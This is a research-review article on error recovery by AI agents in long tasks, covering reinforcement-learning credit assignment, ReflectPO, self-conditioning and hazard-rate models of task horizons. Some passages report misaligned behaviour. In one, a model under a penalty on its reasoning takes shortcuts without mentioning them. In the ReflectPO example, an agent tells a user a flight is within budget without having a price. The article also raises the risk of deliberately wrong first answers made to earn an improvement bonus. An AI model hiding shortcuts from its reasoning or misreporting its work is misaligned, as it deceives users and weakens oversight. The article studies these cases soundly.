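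- Run B misses a line, hits the crash, opens the file and fixes it. Reward 1.
- Runs C and D miss the same line and rerun the tests until they reach the step limit. Reward 0.

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so runs A and B get a credit of +1 and runs C and D get −1. Run B therefore gets as much credit as run A, which was clean. That credit applies to every step of run B's detour, so the edit that missed the line gets +1, just like the repair.

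Over the whole group, the bad edit still loses out. It appears once with +1 and twice with −1, while the clean edit appears once with +1. But the push against the error weakens as the agent gets better at repairing it. If the agent makes the error with probability $e$ and then repairs it with probability $q$, and every other run succeeds, the advantage of making the error is

$$A(\text{error}) = q - \big[1 - e(1-q)\big] = -(1-e)(1-q).$$

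With $e = 0.2$, this is −0.72 when the agent repairs one such error in ten, and −0.08 when it repairs nine in ten. When it repairs them all, every run in the group has the same reward, so every credit is zero and the algorithm no longer favors the clean runs.

An outcome reward alone can therefore produce an agent that makes many errors and fixes them. That may be acceptable for a missed line, which takes only a few extra steps to fix. It is more worrying if the repair depends on the practice environment. For example, an agent might learn to run a conversion script first and restore the data from a copy if the results look wrong, which is dangerous on systems with no copy.

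Some details of the algorithm favour clean runs. The version of GRPO that Zhong and colleagues describe averages each run's credit over its tokens, so each token in a run twice as long gets half the weight. The same rule softens the penalty on long failures. An agent that fails after rerunning the tests fifty times gets a weaker correction per token than one that gives up quickly. A step limit also favours clean runs, because a detour can use up the steps needed to finish.

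### When almost no run succeeds

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied a model that almost never succeeds at its task. They linked grade-school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved 83% of single problems but only 3.6% of chains of five. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 39% of the chains. The researchers attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

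Training only on chains of five problems did not improve the model's results on long chains, because too few attempts earned any reward. If every chain had a 3.6% chance of success, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so all their credits would be zero. The researchers got better results with a curriculum, training the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage made the next one easier to learn from. Training on chains of up to four brought the success rate on chains of five to 9.2%, and the final stage raised it to 9.8%.

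The model answered in a single response, without tools, and the researchers did not measure repairs. Still, the same difficulty applies to any repair that takes several correct actions in a row, because the agent gets no reward for completing only some of them.

A stronger model can also supply the missing guidance. In on-policy distillation, a small student model attempts the task, a larger teacher model assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is close to DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. But DAgger's theory assumes the expert's answers are good in every state. Zhong and colleagues found that a teacher model's guidance became less reliable after the student's errors. In a sample of 800 runs, the gap between student and teacher widened sharply after wrong tool calls, and the teacher's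 predictions became more uncertain. The teacher rarely makes such errors, so the states they lead to are unfamiliar to it.

Their method, SOD, therefore weakens the teacher's influence when the two models diverge. Let $d_k$ be the average gap between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the student's tokens in step $k$. The weight on the teacher's guidance in that step is roughly $d_1/d_k$, up to a cap. If the gap is four times as wide as at the first step, the guidance gets a quarter of the weight. The weight rises again if the student recovers and the gap narrows. An outcome reward applies throughout, so the student relies on it most in the states that follow its errors.

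The researchers compared several ways of training student models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

| Training | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| GRPO | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| SOD | 24.2 | 43.0 |

For the larger student, GRPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning on recorded solutions, and neither method helped the smaller one. Sampling the agent's own states is therefore not enough if the reward provides too little information about what to do in them. These are overall scores, so they don't show which method's agent would do best starting from the same error.

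### From failed self-correction to reasoning models

Language models were once poor at correcting themselves even in short tasks. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy often fell because the models changed correct answers to wrong ones.

SCoRe, a method that Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own answers. The model answers a question, then tries again without being told whether the first answer was right. Fine-tuning on recorded corrections had worked poorly, partly because the recorded mistakes differed from those the trained model made. Models also tended to give their best answer first and then barely change it. SCoRe's first training stage therefore kept first answers close to the original model's and rewarded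 good second answers. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improving on the first. On math problems, revising answers lowered the original model's accuracy but raised the trained model's.

A model could earn the bonus for improvement by giving a wrong first answer when it could have given a correct one, then fixing it. Rewarding correct first answers as well discourages this.

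DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made self-correction part of a much longer process of written reasoning. DeepSeek trained an early version by reinforcement learning, without worked examples of reasoning. That model began to return to earlier steps and check them, although the reward came mainly from the final answer. In SCoRe and R1, the mistake is usually in an answer or argument the model has just written, whereas an agent's mistakes can stay in its context for hundreds of steps.

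### Self-conditioning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether past errors make new ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the first group tested, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

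The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Earlier errors did not count again, so the drop in accuracy means the models made new errors more often.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. If the history is fully correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 comes from length. Adding errors while keeping the length the same then shows how much further accuracy falls because of them.

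Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a correct history, and it fell further as the researchers added errors to it. They call this second effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and after a history full of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum.

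Larger models handled long tasks better but still showed self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, behaved differently. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to reason, and it may have trained them to produce a correct answer instead of a plausible continuation.

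The experiment does not isolate that cause, though. The software also removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, so they may have been immune because they ignored the bad history. Models without thinking also did better when the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns, which supports this explanation. Models prompted to reason step by step, without the thinking mode, still showed self-conditioning.

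Telling models to check their earlier totals did not reliably fix the problem. It helped Google's Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The adding task measures whether old errors cause new ones, not whether a model repairs the old ones. An agent could be free of self-conditioning and still build on a corrupted file. Deleting the history is also riskier in real work, where step 90 may depend on step 5. To see whether the effect occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something similar played a part in 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household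 tasks in text. In many of these runs, the agent kept repeating a failed approach. The researchers acknowledge that judging which steps were wrong in such tasks is subjective.

### ReflectPO

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce a repair only after the agent happens to make one. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) tried to make repairs more common in training. They first measured how often a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters recovered without extra training on two benchmarks of tool use in long conversations, BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn and τ²-Bench. The latter simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each run and marked the errors. It counted an error as repaired only if the agent acted to fix it and the record showed that the fix worked.

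About 84% of runs contained at least one error. The agent repaired 19% of its faulty steps, and it repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that had any (3% on τ²-Bench).

ReflectPO creates extra practice at recovery in five stages:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times.
2. A program looks for two signs of trouble. One is a point where runs with identical histories took different actions and ended with different rewards. The other is a loop, in which the same two actions and results occur again later in the run.
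3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads that part of the run and writes a hint. For a point where runs diverged, it compares the run with the lowest reward with another that scored at least as well.
4. The program restores a saved copy of the environment from after the trouble began, adds the hint to the latest result, and lets the agent finish the task.
5. The algorithm trains the agent on the original runs and the new ones, but removes the hints from the text first.

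Removing the hints teaches the agent to take the better actions without them. In one pharmacy task, the agent had searched for medicines by dosage, using terms such as "850mg tablet", and found nothing. The hint suggested searching by name to see how the catalogue recorded dosages. The agent then searched for "850mg" and found the medicine. The run's score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, but that was enough to give the new actions positive credit. If a hint is bad and the new run scores lower than the original, the credit is negative.

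Only the actions after the restart share in this credit, so a successful rescue does not reward the error that made it necessary. For the original runs, ReflectPO arranges runs with the same history into a tree and compares the average reward before and after each choice. If $\bar r(v)$ is the average reward of all runs that pass through point $v$, and action $a$ leads from there to point $u$, the raw credit is

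$$A(v,a) = \bar r(u) - \bar r(v).$$

Applied to the four billing runs, this gives quite different credit from GRPO's:

| Action | GRPO credit | Tree credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the function everywhere (A) | +1 | +1/2 |
| Miss a line (B) | +1 | −1/6 |
| Miss a line (C and D) | −1 | −1/6 |
| Open the file after the crash (B) | +1 | +2/3 |
| Rerun the tests after the crash (C and D) | −1 | −1/3 |

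The average reward is 1/2 before the edit and 1/3 after the bad edit, so the bad edit gets −1/6 even in the run that succeeded. Opening the file raises the average from 1/3 to 1, so it gets +2/3. ReflectPO then rescales these values, so only the signs are directly comparable with GRPO's. The rule works only where several runs share an identical history of tool calls and results. Between such points, each action gets the same credit as the last choice at which runs diverged.

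To test how training affects recovery, Li and Cai compared the untrained 8-billion-parameter model with two trained versions, one trained with Reinforce++, an ordinary method that learns from outcomes, and the other with ReflectPO. Because all three start from the same model, this comparison is better evidence about reinforcement learning than comparisons between different companies' models.

Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors but left the share that the agent repaired largely unchanged. ReflectPO reduced errors further. Compared with Reinforce++, it also raised the share of faulty steps that the agent repaired by 2.5 percentage points, and the share of faulty runs in which the agent repaired every error by 2.7 points. If the repair rate under Reinforce++ stayed near the original 19%, ReflectPO raised it to only about 21%, leaving nearly four in five errors unrepaired.

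Ordinary training with outcome rewards seems to have taught this agent to avoid errors more than to repair them. That fits the arithmetic above, since repairs were too rare to provide much practice. But an agent can get better at repair even while its repair rate stays constant. If training removes the easiest errors, which the agent would often have repaired, the remaining ones are harder to repair, and the agent has to improve just to keep the same rate.

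Overall benchmark scores rose more clearly. Li and Cai also tested versions of ReflectPO with some of its parts removed:

| Training of the 8-billion model | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Reinforce++ | 43.5 | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| Reinforce++ with tree credit | 46.9 | 32.7 | 43.2 |
| Tree credit and hints from comparisons | 48.4 | 36.3 | 45.3 |
| Tree credit and hints from loops | 47.6 | 34.9 | 44.3 |
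| Full ReflectPO | 48.1 | 37.4 | 45.4 |

Better credit assignment accounts for about half of the gain over Reinforce++, and practice at recovery accounts for the rest. Each kind of hint helped by itself, but adding loop hints to comparison hints raised the overall score by less than 0.1 points. For a 4-billion-parameter version, almost all the improvement on τ²-Bench came from the phone-company tasks, where the score rose from 14.4 to 26.3. Fission-GRPO, an earlier method that also trains agents on their failed tool calls, improved the larger model but made the smaller one slightly worse than it was before training.

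Li and Cai's example of a successful recovery also contains an error that the agent did not repair. A user asked for a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan, and the agent set the limit to 20,000 in a tool that expected US dollars. The error was silent because the tool accepted the value, but the agent caught it in the next step by comparing two numbers it already had, and changed the limit to $2,857.14. The user then asked for a flight costing no more than $2,500. The agent booked one and told the user that the cost was within the allowable range, although it had noted in its reasoning that the tool had not returned a price.

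### What would penalties for visible mistakes teach?

An agent trained with outcome rewards may keep making errors and repairing them, so a developer might want to penalise every error in a run, even one the agent later fixes. An accident at Google suggests how such a penalty could go wrong.

Google penalized reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run, which did not produce any released model, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model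 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while those the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned, although it comes from a single pair of runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

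A shortcut is not the same thing as an honest mistake, but a penalty for visible mistakes would create a similar incentive. Suppose an agent has made an error and can run a test that will reveal it. Let $q$ be the chance that it then repairs the error, $v$ the chance that the final score catches an error left unrepaired, and $c$ the penalty for an error that a test reveals. If a run otherwise earns 1 and loses everything when the final score catches an error, the expected rewards are

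$$\text{test: } 1 - (1-q)v - c, \qquad \text{skip the test: } 1 - v.$$

Testing is worthwhile only if $c < qv$. With a 50% chance of repair and a 40% chance that the final score catches the error, any penalty above 0.2 makes it better to skip the test. If the final score can't catch the error, $v$ is zero, and any penalty at all makes skipping better. The penalty would therefore discourage testing most when the final score is least likely to catch an unrepaired error.

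A penalty on admissions of error would not change the tests, but it could suppress remarks like the one in which the budget agent recognised its mistake. The agent might then make the same repairs silently, or it might stop making them if writing down the problem helps it work out what to do. In either case, a person reading the record of the run would have less information.

Tree credit can discourage an error without penalizing the agent for discovering it. Runs that contain the bad edit score lower on average, whether or not a test exposed the problem along the way, so training makes the edit less probable. This works only if the final score reflects the damage, which it would not for the old London records.

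## What recovery does to the odds of finishing a long task

The formula $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ treats every error as fatal, which is wrong for an agent that repairs some of its errors. Adding repair to the model takes only one extra state. The resulting model shows how much a given repair rate improves the odds of finishing a long task, and why irreversible errors limit those odds even if the agent repairs every other error.

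### A model with three states

Suppose an agent is on track, in error or lost at each step. An agent on track makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$. An agent in error gets back on track with probability $r$, becomes lost with probability $q$, and otherwise stays in error. A lost agent stays lost. In the billing job, the agent was in error from step 40 until it repaired the missed line, and lost once its script had overwritten the old records.

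Every error ends in recovery or in loss. The share that ends in recovery is $r/(q+r)$, and the share that ends in loss is $q/(q+r)$. If errors are rare and end quickly, the agent spends nearly all its steps on track, so its chance of becoming lost at each step is roughly the chance of an error times the chance that the error ends badly:

$$h \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{q}{q+r}.$$

This is the agent's long-run hazard rate, where a hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. The chance of finishing $n$ steps is about $(1-h)^n$. The half-life, which is the number of steps that the agent has a 50% chance of finishing, is about $0.69/h$. With an error on 1% of steps, the results are:

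| Errors repaired | Hazard per step | Success over 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 55% | 0.45% | 64% | 154 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

The middle row is close to a real measurement, the self-recovery rate of 54.8% in *When to Intervene?*.

The exact hazard is the smaller root of $h^2 - (\varepsilon + q + r)h + \varepsilon q = 0$, but the approximation is good enough for most purposes. For example, if $r = 0.11$ and $q = 0.09$, the agent repairs 55% of its errors and an error lasts five steps on average. An exact calculation gives the agent a 63% chance of being on track after 100 steps and a 66% chance of not being lost. The difference is the chance that it is still in the middle of an error.

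The approximate hazard depends on $r$ and $q$ only through their ratio, so doubling $r$, the rate at which the agent finds its errors, has the same effect as halving $q$, the rate at which those errors become fatal. Training can raise $r$, and a workspace with backups and a delay before changes take effect can lower $q$.

An extra repair also lengthens the half-life more when the agent already repairs a larger share of its errors. Repairing a share $\rho$ of errors multiplies the half-life by $1/(1-\rho)$ if every unrepaired error is fatal. Under that assumption, the 2.5-point gain that Li and Cai achieved, from about 19%, would lengthen the half-life by about 3%. The same gain would lengthen it by a third for an agent that already repaired 90% of its errors. A weak agent can therefore usually progress to longer tasks faster by making fewer errors than by repairing more of them.

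A higher repair rate slows the decline in success as tasks get longer, but the decline is still exponential. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has almost the same success curve as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs nothing. Success rates at different lengths therefore cannot show whether an agent recovers well or rarely errs.

A constant $r$ is a simplification. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, unaided recovery was 0% when 20 or 25 steps had passed since the error. The formula for $h$ still holds if $r$ falls as an error ages, provided that $\rho$ is the share of errors the agent eventually repairs and that repairs are short compared with the whole task. Slow repairs also lengthen the run, by about a fifth if errors occur on 1% of steps and each takes 20 steps to fix.

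*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) extends the three-state model to any number of intermediate states. Its program groups similar steps into states, counts how often runs move from one state to another, and calculates the chance of success within a given number of steps. It also checks whether the current state is enough to predict the next one and whether the chances stay the same during a run, both of which the three-state model assumes. On seven sets of test data, the program's predicted success curves stayed within about five percentage points of the curves for runs it had not used. These were controlled simulations, though, and the researchers left raw records from standard agent benchmarks for future work.

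### The ceiling that irreversible errors set

Some errors have no remedy, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. Let $i$ be the share of errors that send the agent straight to the lost state, and let $\rho$ now be the share of the other errors that it repairs. The hazard becomes

$$h \approx \varepsilon\,\big[\,i + (1-i)(1-\rho)\,\big].$$

Perfect repair ($\rho = 1$) still leaves a hazard of $\varepsilon i$. Recovery can therefore lengthen the half-life by at most a factor of $1/i$, which is 20 if 5% of errors are irreversible. The table gives half-lives in steps, again assuming an error on 1% of steps.

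| Repairable errors repaired | None irreversible | 1% irreversible | 5% irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 55% | 154 | 152 | 145 |
| 90% | 693 | 636 | 478 |
| 99% | 6,931 | 3,483 | 1,165 |
| 100% | No limit | 6,931 | 1,386 |

At a 55% repair rate, irreversible errors hardly matter because the agent fails to repair so many others, but at 99% they account for most failures. A developer who tests a mediocre agent could easily conclude that irreversible errors are a minor problem, then find that they limit how often its successor can finish a long task.

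The ceiling on the half-life depends on the rate of irreversible errors per step, $\varepsilon i$. If training removes only errors that the agent could have repaired, $\varepsilon$ falls and $i$ rises, but their product stays the same. In the last column, this rate is one per 2,000 steps, so better repair alone cannot raise the half-life above 1,386 steps.

Measuring $i$ is difficult. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable if the researchers never saw the agent recover from it, but notes that recovery may still have been possible. Such counts therefore put an upper limit on the irreversible share, and they apply only to the tools the agent had at the time.

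### A constant hazard

METR's time-horizon data give agents' success rates at many task lengths, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans rather than by the number of steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that these data fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each human minute of a task, if it hasn't already failed. The model fits about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Under this model, an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is its half-life.

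Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

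Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that AI agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The last inference is weak because frequent recovery also produces an exponential curve in the three-state model. We would therefore expect a constant hazard whether agents repair none of their errors or 90% of them.

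People did not fit the pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would put it at about 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also suggested that the difference may arise because the human data combine people of different ability.

### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with length:

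$$S(t) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right].$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. The hazard rises with length if $\kappa$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. At $\kappa = 0.6$, the hazard drops by about 60% with every tenfold increase in length.

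In Hamilton's analysis, $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model, and this changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

Ord reports that estimates of $\kappa$ cluster around 0.6 for AI models, while the estimate for people is about 0.37. Newer models had a larger $\lambda$ but much the same $\kappa$. A larger $\lambda$ lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. Either fewer errors or more repairs would have this effect, so the finding does not show which drove progress. Estimates for individual models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which led Ord to expect a low,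 human-like $\kappa$. He was "pretty puzzled" that the estimate turned out similar to those of other AI models.

The shape of the curve matters most far from the 50% horizon, where there is little data. METR's own log-logistic curve is $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta})$, where $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ again sets the steepness. The table compares three agents with a 10-hour half-life. The value of 0.8 for $\beta$ is only an illustration.

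| Curve | Success at 1 hour | Success at 100 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($\kappa = 1$) | 93% | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| Weibull ($\kappa = 0.6$) | 84% | 6% | 31 seconds |
| Log-logistic ($\beta = 0.8$) | 86% | 14% | 2 minutes |

A falling hazard therefore makes an agent more likely to finish very long tasks but less likely to finish short ones. At $\kappa = 0.6$, the agent is about 65 times as likely to finish a 100-hour task as it would be under a constant hazard, but more than twice as likely to fail a one-hour task. The advantage at 100 hours depends heavily on $\kappa$. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton put $\kappa$ for the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and at 0.9 the success rate at 100 hours would be only 0.4%.

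Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull, which he thought more plausible in advance, and noted that it gave 99% horizons about a twentieth as long. He concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work needs that level of reliability. The curves can also give implausible answers at this extreme, such as a 99% horizon of under half a second for the human $\kappa$ of 0.37 and a 10-hour half-life.

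Choices about the analysis have also started to affect the 50% horizons. METR explains in a March 2026 research note that the results become more sensitive to these choices as models solve more of the existing tasks. Correcting one mistake in METR's fitting method had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

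### Does a falling hazard show recovery?

In the three-state model, the hazard starts near zero, because an agent has to make an error before it can become lost, and then rises to $h$ and stays there. For the hazard to fall during a run, the agent would have to err less or repair more as the run went on. The model does not support reading a falling hazard as a sign that an agent that has got through the early part of a task can recover from later errors, or people's lower $\kappa$ as a sign that they do this better than AI agents.

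A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any such change. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 30 hours on five eighths of tasks and 1.5 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is then 85% at one hour, 50% at 10 hours and 6% at 100 hours, almost exactly the figures for $\kappa = 0.6$. The hazard seems to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks once they are more than a few hours long. At 10 hours, more than 99% of its successes are on easy tasks, so beyond that the average falls at their slower rate.

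Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao proved a general version. A suitable mixture of constant hazards can exactly produce any log-logistic curve with $\beta$ of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less. Mixtures in which the hazard rises within every task can produce the same curves. A $\kappa$ of 0.6 therefore rules out only within-task hazards that fall faster than that value implies. For log-logistic curves, $\beta$ is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is almost exactly a quarter.

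Another problem is that each point on a horizon curve comes from separate tasks of a given length, and METR does not follow a single run to see when it goes wrong. If the failure rate per human minute is lower on eight-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, that may be because the longer tasks contain more routine minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating task difficulty to human time. It predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight-line relation on all 12 of their measures, and it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. If the curve showed how the hazard of failure changes within a task, agents would almost stop failing after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth. It is much more likely that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI models as its two-minute ones.

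Counting the agent's own steps would not solve the problem, because errors add steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Long runs would then look dangerous partly because errors had made them long.

### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs of the same task help separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were independent and the baseline curve gave the right odds. Like GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on tasks of about two hours, this points to large differences between tasks, which makes the mixture explanation more plausible.

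Zhao turned this into a test. Suppose a task has a constant hazard $z$. One run at length $t$ succeeds with probability $e^{-zt}$, and two independent runs both succeed with probability

$$e^{-zt} \times e^{-zt} = e^{-z(2t)},$$

which is the chance that one run would succeed at twice the length. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. Under constant hazards, then, the share of four-hour tasks that an agent completes in both of two attempts should equal its ordinary success rate on eight-hour tasks. A higher share would point to a hazard that rises within tasks, and a lower share to one that falls.

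Zhao's main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's two public datasets. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the results suggested a rising hazard for all five in the older dataset and nine of the ten in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, this result held for only three of the five and none of the ten. An anonymous conference submission that Zhao cites also found rising hazards in METR's data after correcting for differences in difficulty.

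Both corrections assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work would be as a complete short task. Zhao went on to test this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. The model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

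Three more experiments, each with new chains, gave the same result. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by about 32 percentage points. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though the extra numbers added only 144 tokens on the first model.

If longer agent tasks are also harder from the start, METR's data would seem to show the hazard rising even where it doesn't. The rising hazard in Zhao's analysis may therefore be no more real than the falling one in Hamilton's. Both analyses use only the final result of each run, so neither can show how well agents recover.

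### What happens inside a run

Records of individual steps give more direct evidence. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied records of 2,518 agent runs, with every step in the software engineering and computer-use runs labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

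Errors thus come in clusters, so more runs have none. With the software figures, about 43% of 28-step runs (the average length in that domain) would be error-free, compared with about 25% if errors were equally common but independent.

Part of this clustering may again come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose a tenth of all steps came from runs with an error rate of 42% and the rest from runs with an error rate of 0.5%, and that errors within each run were independent. The next step would then be wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 38% of the time after a wrong one, very close to the software figures. A wrong step would predict another only because it is more likely to have come from a high-error run.

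Rahman and colleagues have other evidence that some errors cause later ones. They asked AI judges to decide whether each mistake was fresh or followed from an earlier one. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of runs and 39% in the last third. Two judges agreed only moderately well, so the exact shares are uncertain. The clearest evidence of cause and effect is still the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their adding task, although the model had no sign in that task that anything was wrong.

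Clustering is compatible with the three-state model if the wrong steps in a cluster belong to one period in the error state. Among the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, only 30.5% of those that made a mistake went on to solve the task. This figure only approximates the model's repair rate, because a run can fix its first mistake and fail because of another, or succeed without fixing the first. The model also doesn't account for the roughly 43% of failed runs in which annotators found no single mistake that sent the run wrong and the failure built up gradually.

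Deep-research agents, which search for sources and write up an answer, show a similar concentration of errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides each run into short segments and reports errors in 17.4% of segments from failed runs and 6.3% of segments from successful runs. Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained at least one error. Measuring errors only in failed runs would therefore overstate the error rate for runs in general and miss many errors that do not cause a run to fail.

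Evidence on when errors happen is harder to interpret. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that the earliest fault contributing to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. A hazard that starts high and then falls could explain this timing, but so could a steady rate of between three and four such faults per run.

Zhao's arithmetic experiments followed the same runs throughout, so they can test whether the hazard rises or falls without comparing different tasks. If Qwen3-8B had a constant hazard on each 48-step chain, its chance of completing the chain would be the square of its chance of completing the first half. Its actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower than this in the first experiment, and it also fell short in the later ones. On at least some chains, then, the hazard was higher in the second half. An agent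 that can run tests gets feedback that this model did not have, so its hazard need not rise in the same way.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct answer to step 24, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. The new prompt had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. An agent could use this method in real work only if a person or program first checked that the intermediate result was correct.

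## Where recovery fails: noticing, locating and repairing an error

A repair rate shows how often an agent recovers, but not what goes wrong when it doesn't. To recover, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the action that caused it, repair the damage and finish the task. Its chance of recovering from an error is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it got through the stages before:

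$$P(\text{recover}) = P(\text{notice})\cdot P(\text{locate}\mid\text{notice})\cdot P(\text{repair}\mid\text{locate})\cdot P(\text{finish}\mid\text{repair}).$$

An agent that gets through each stage 70% of the time recovers from only 24% of its errors. Making any one stage perfect would raise this to 34%.

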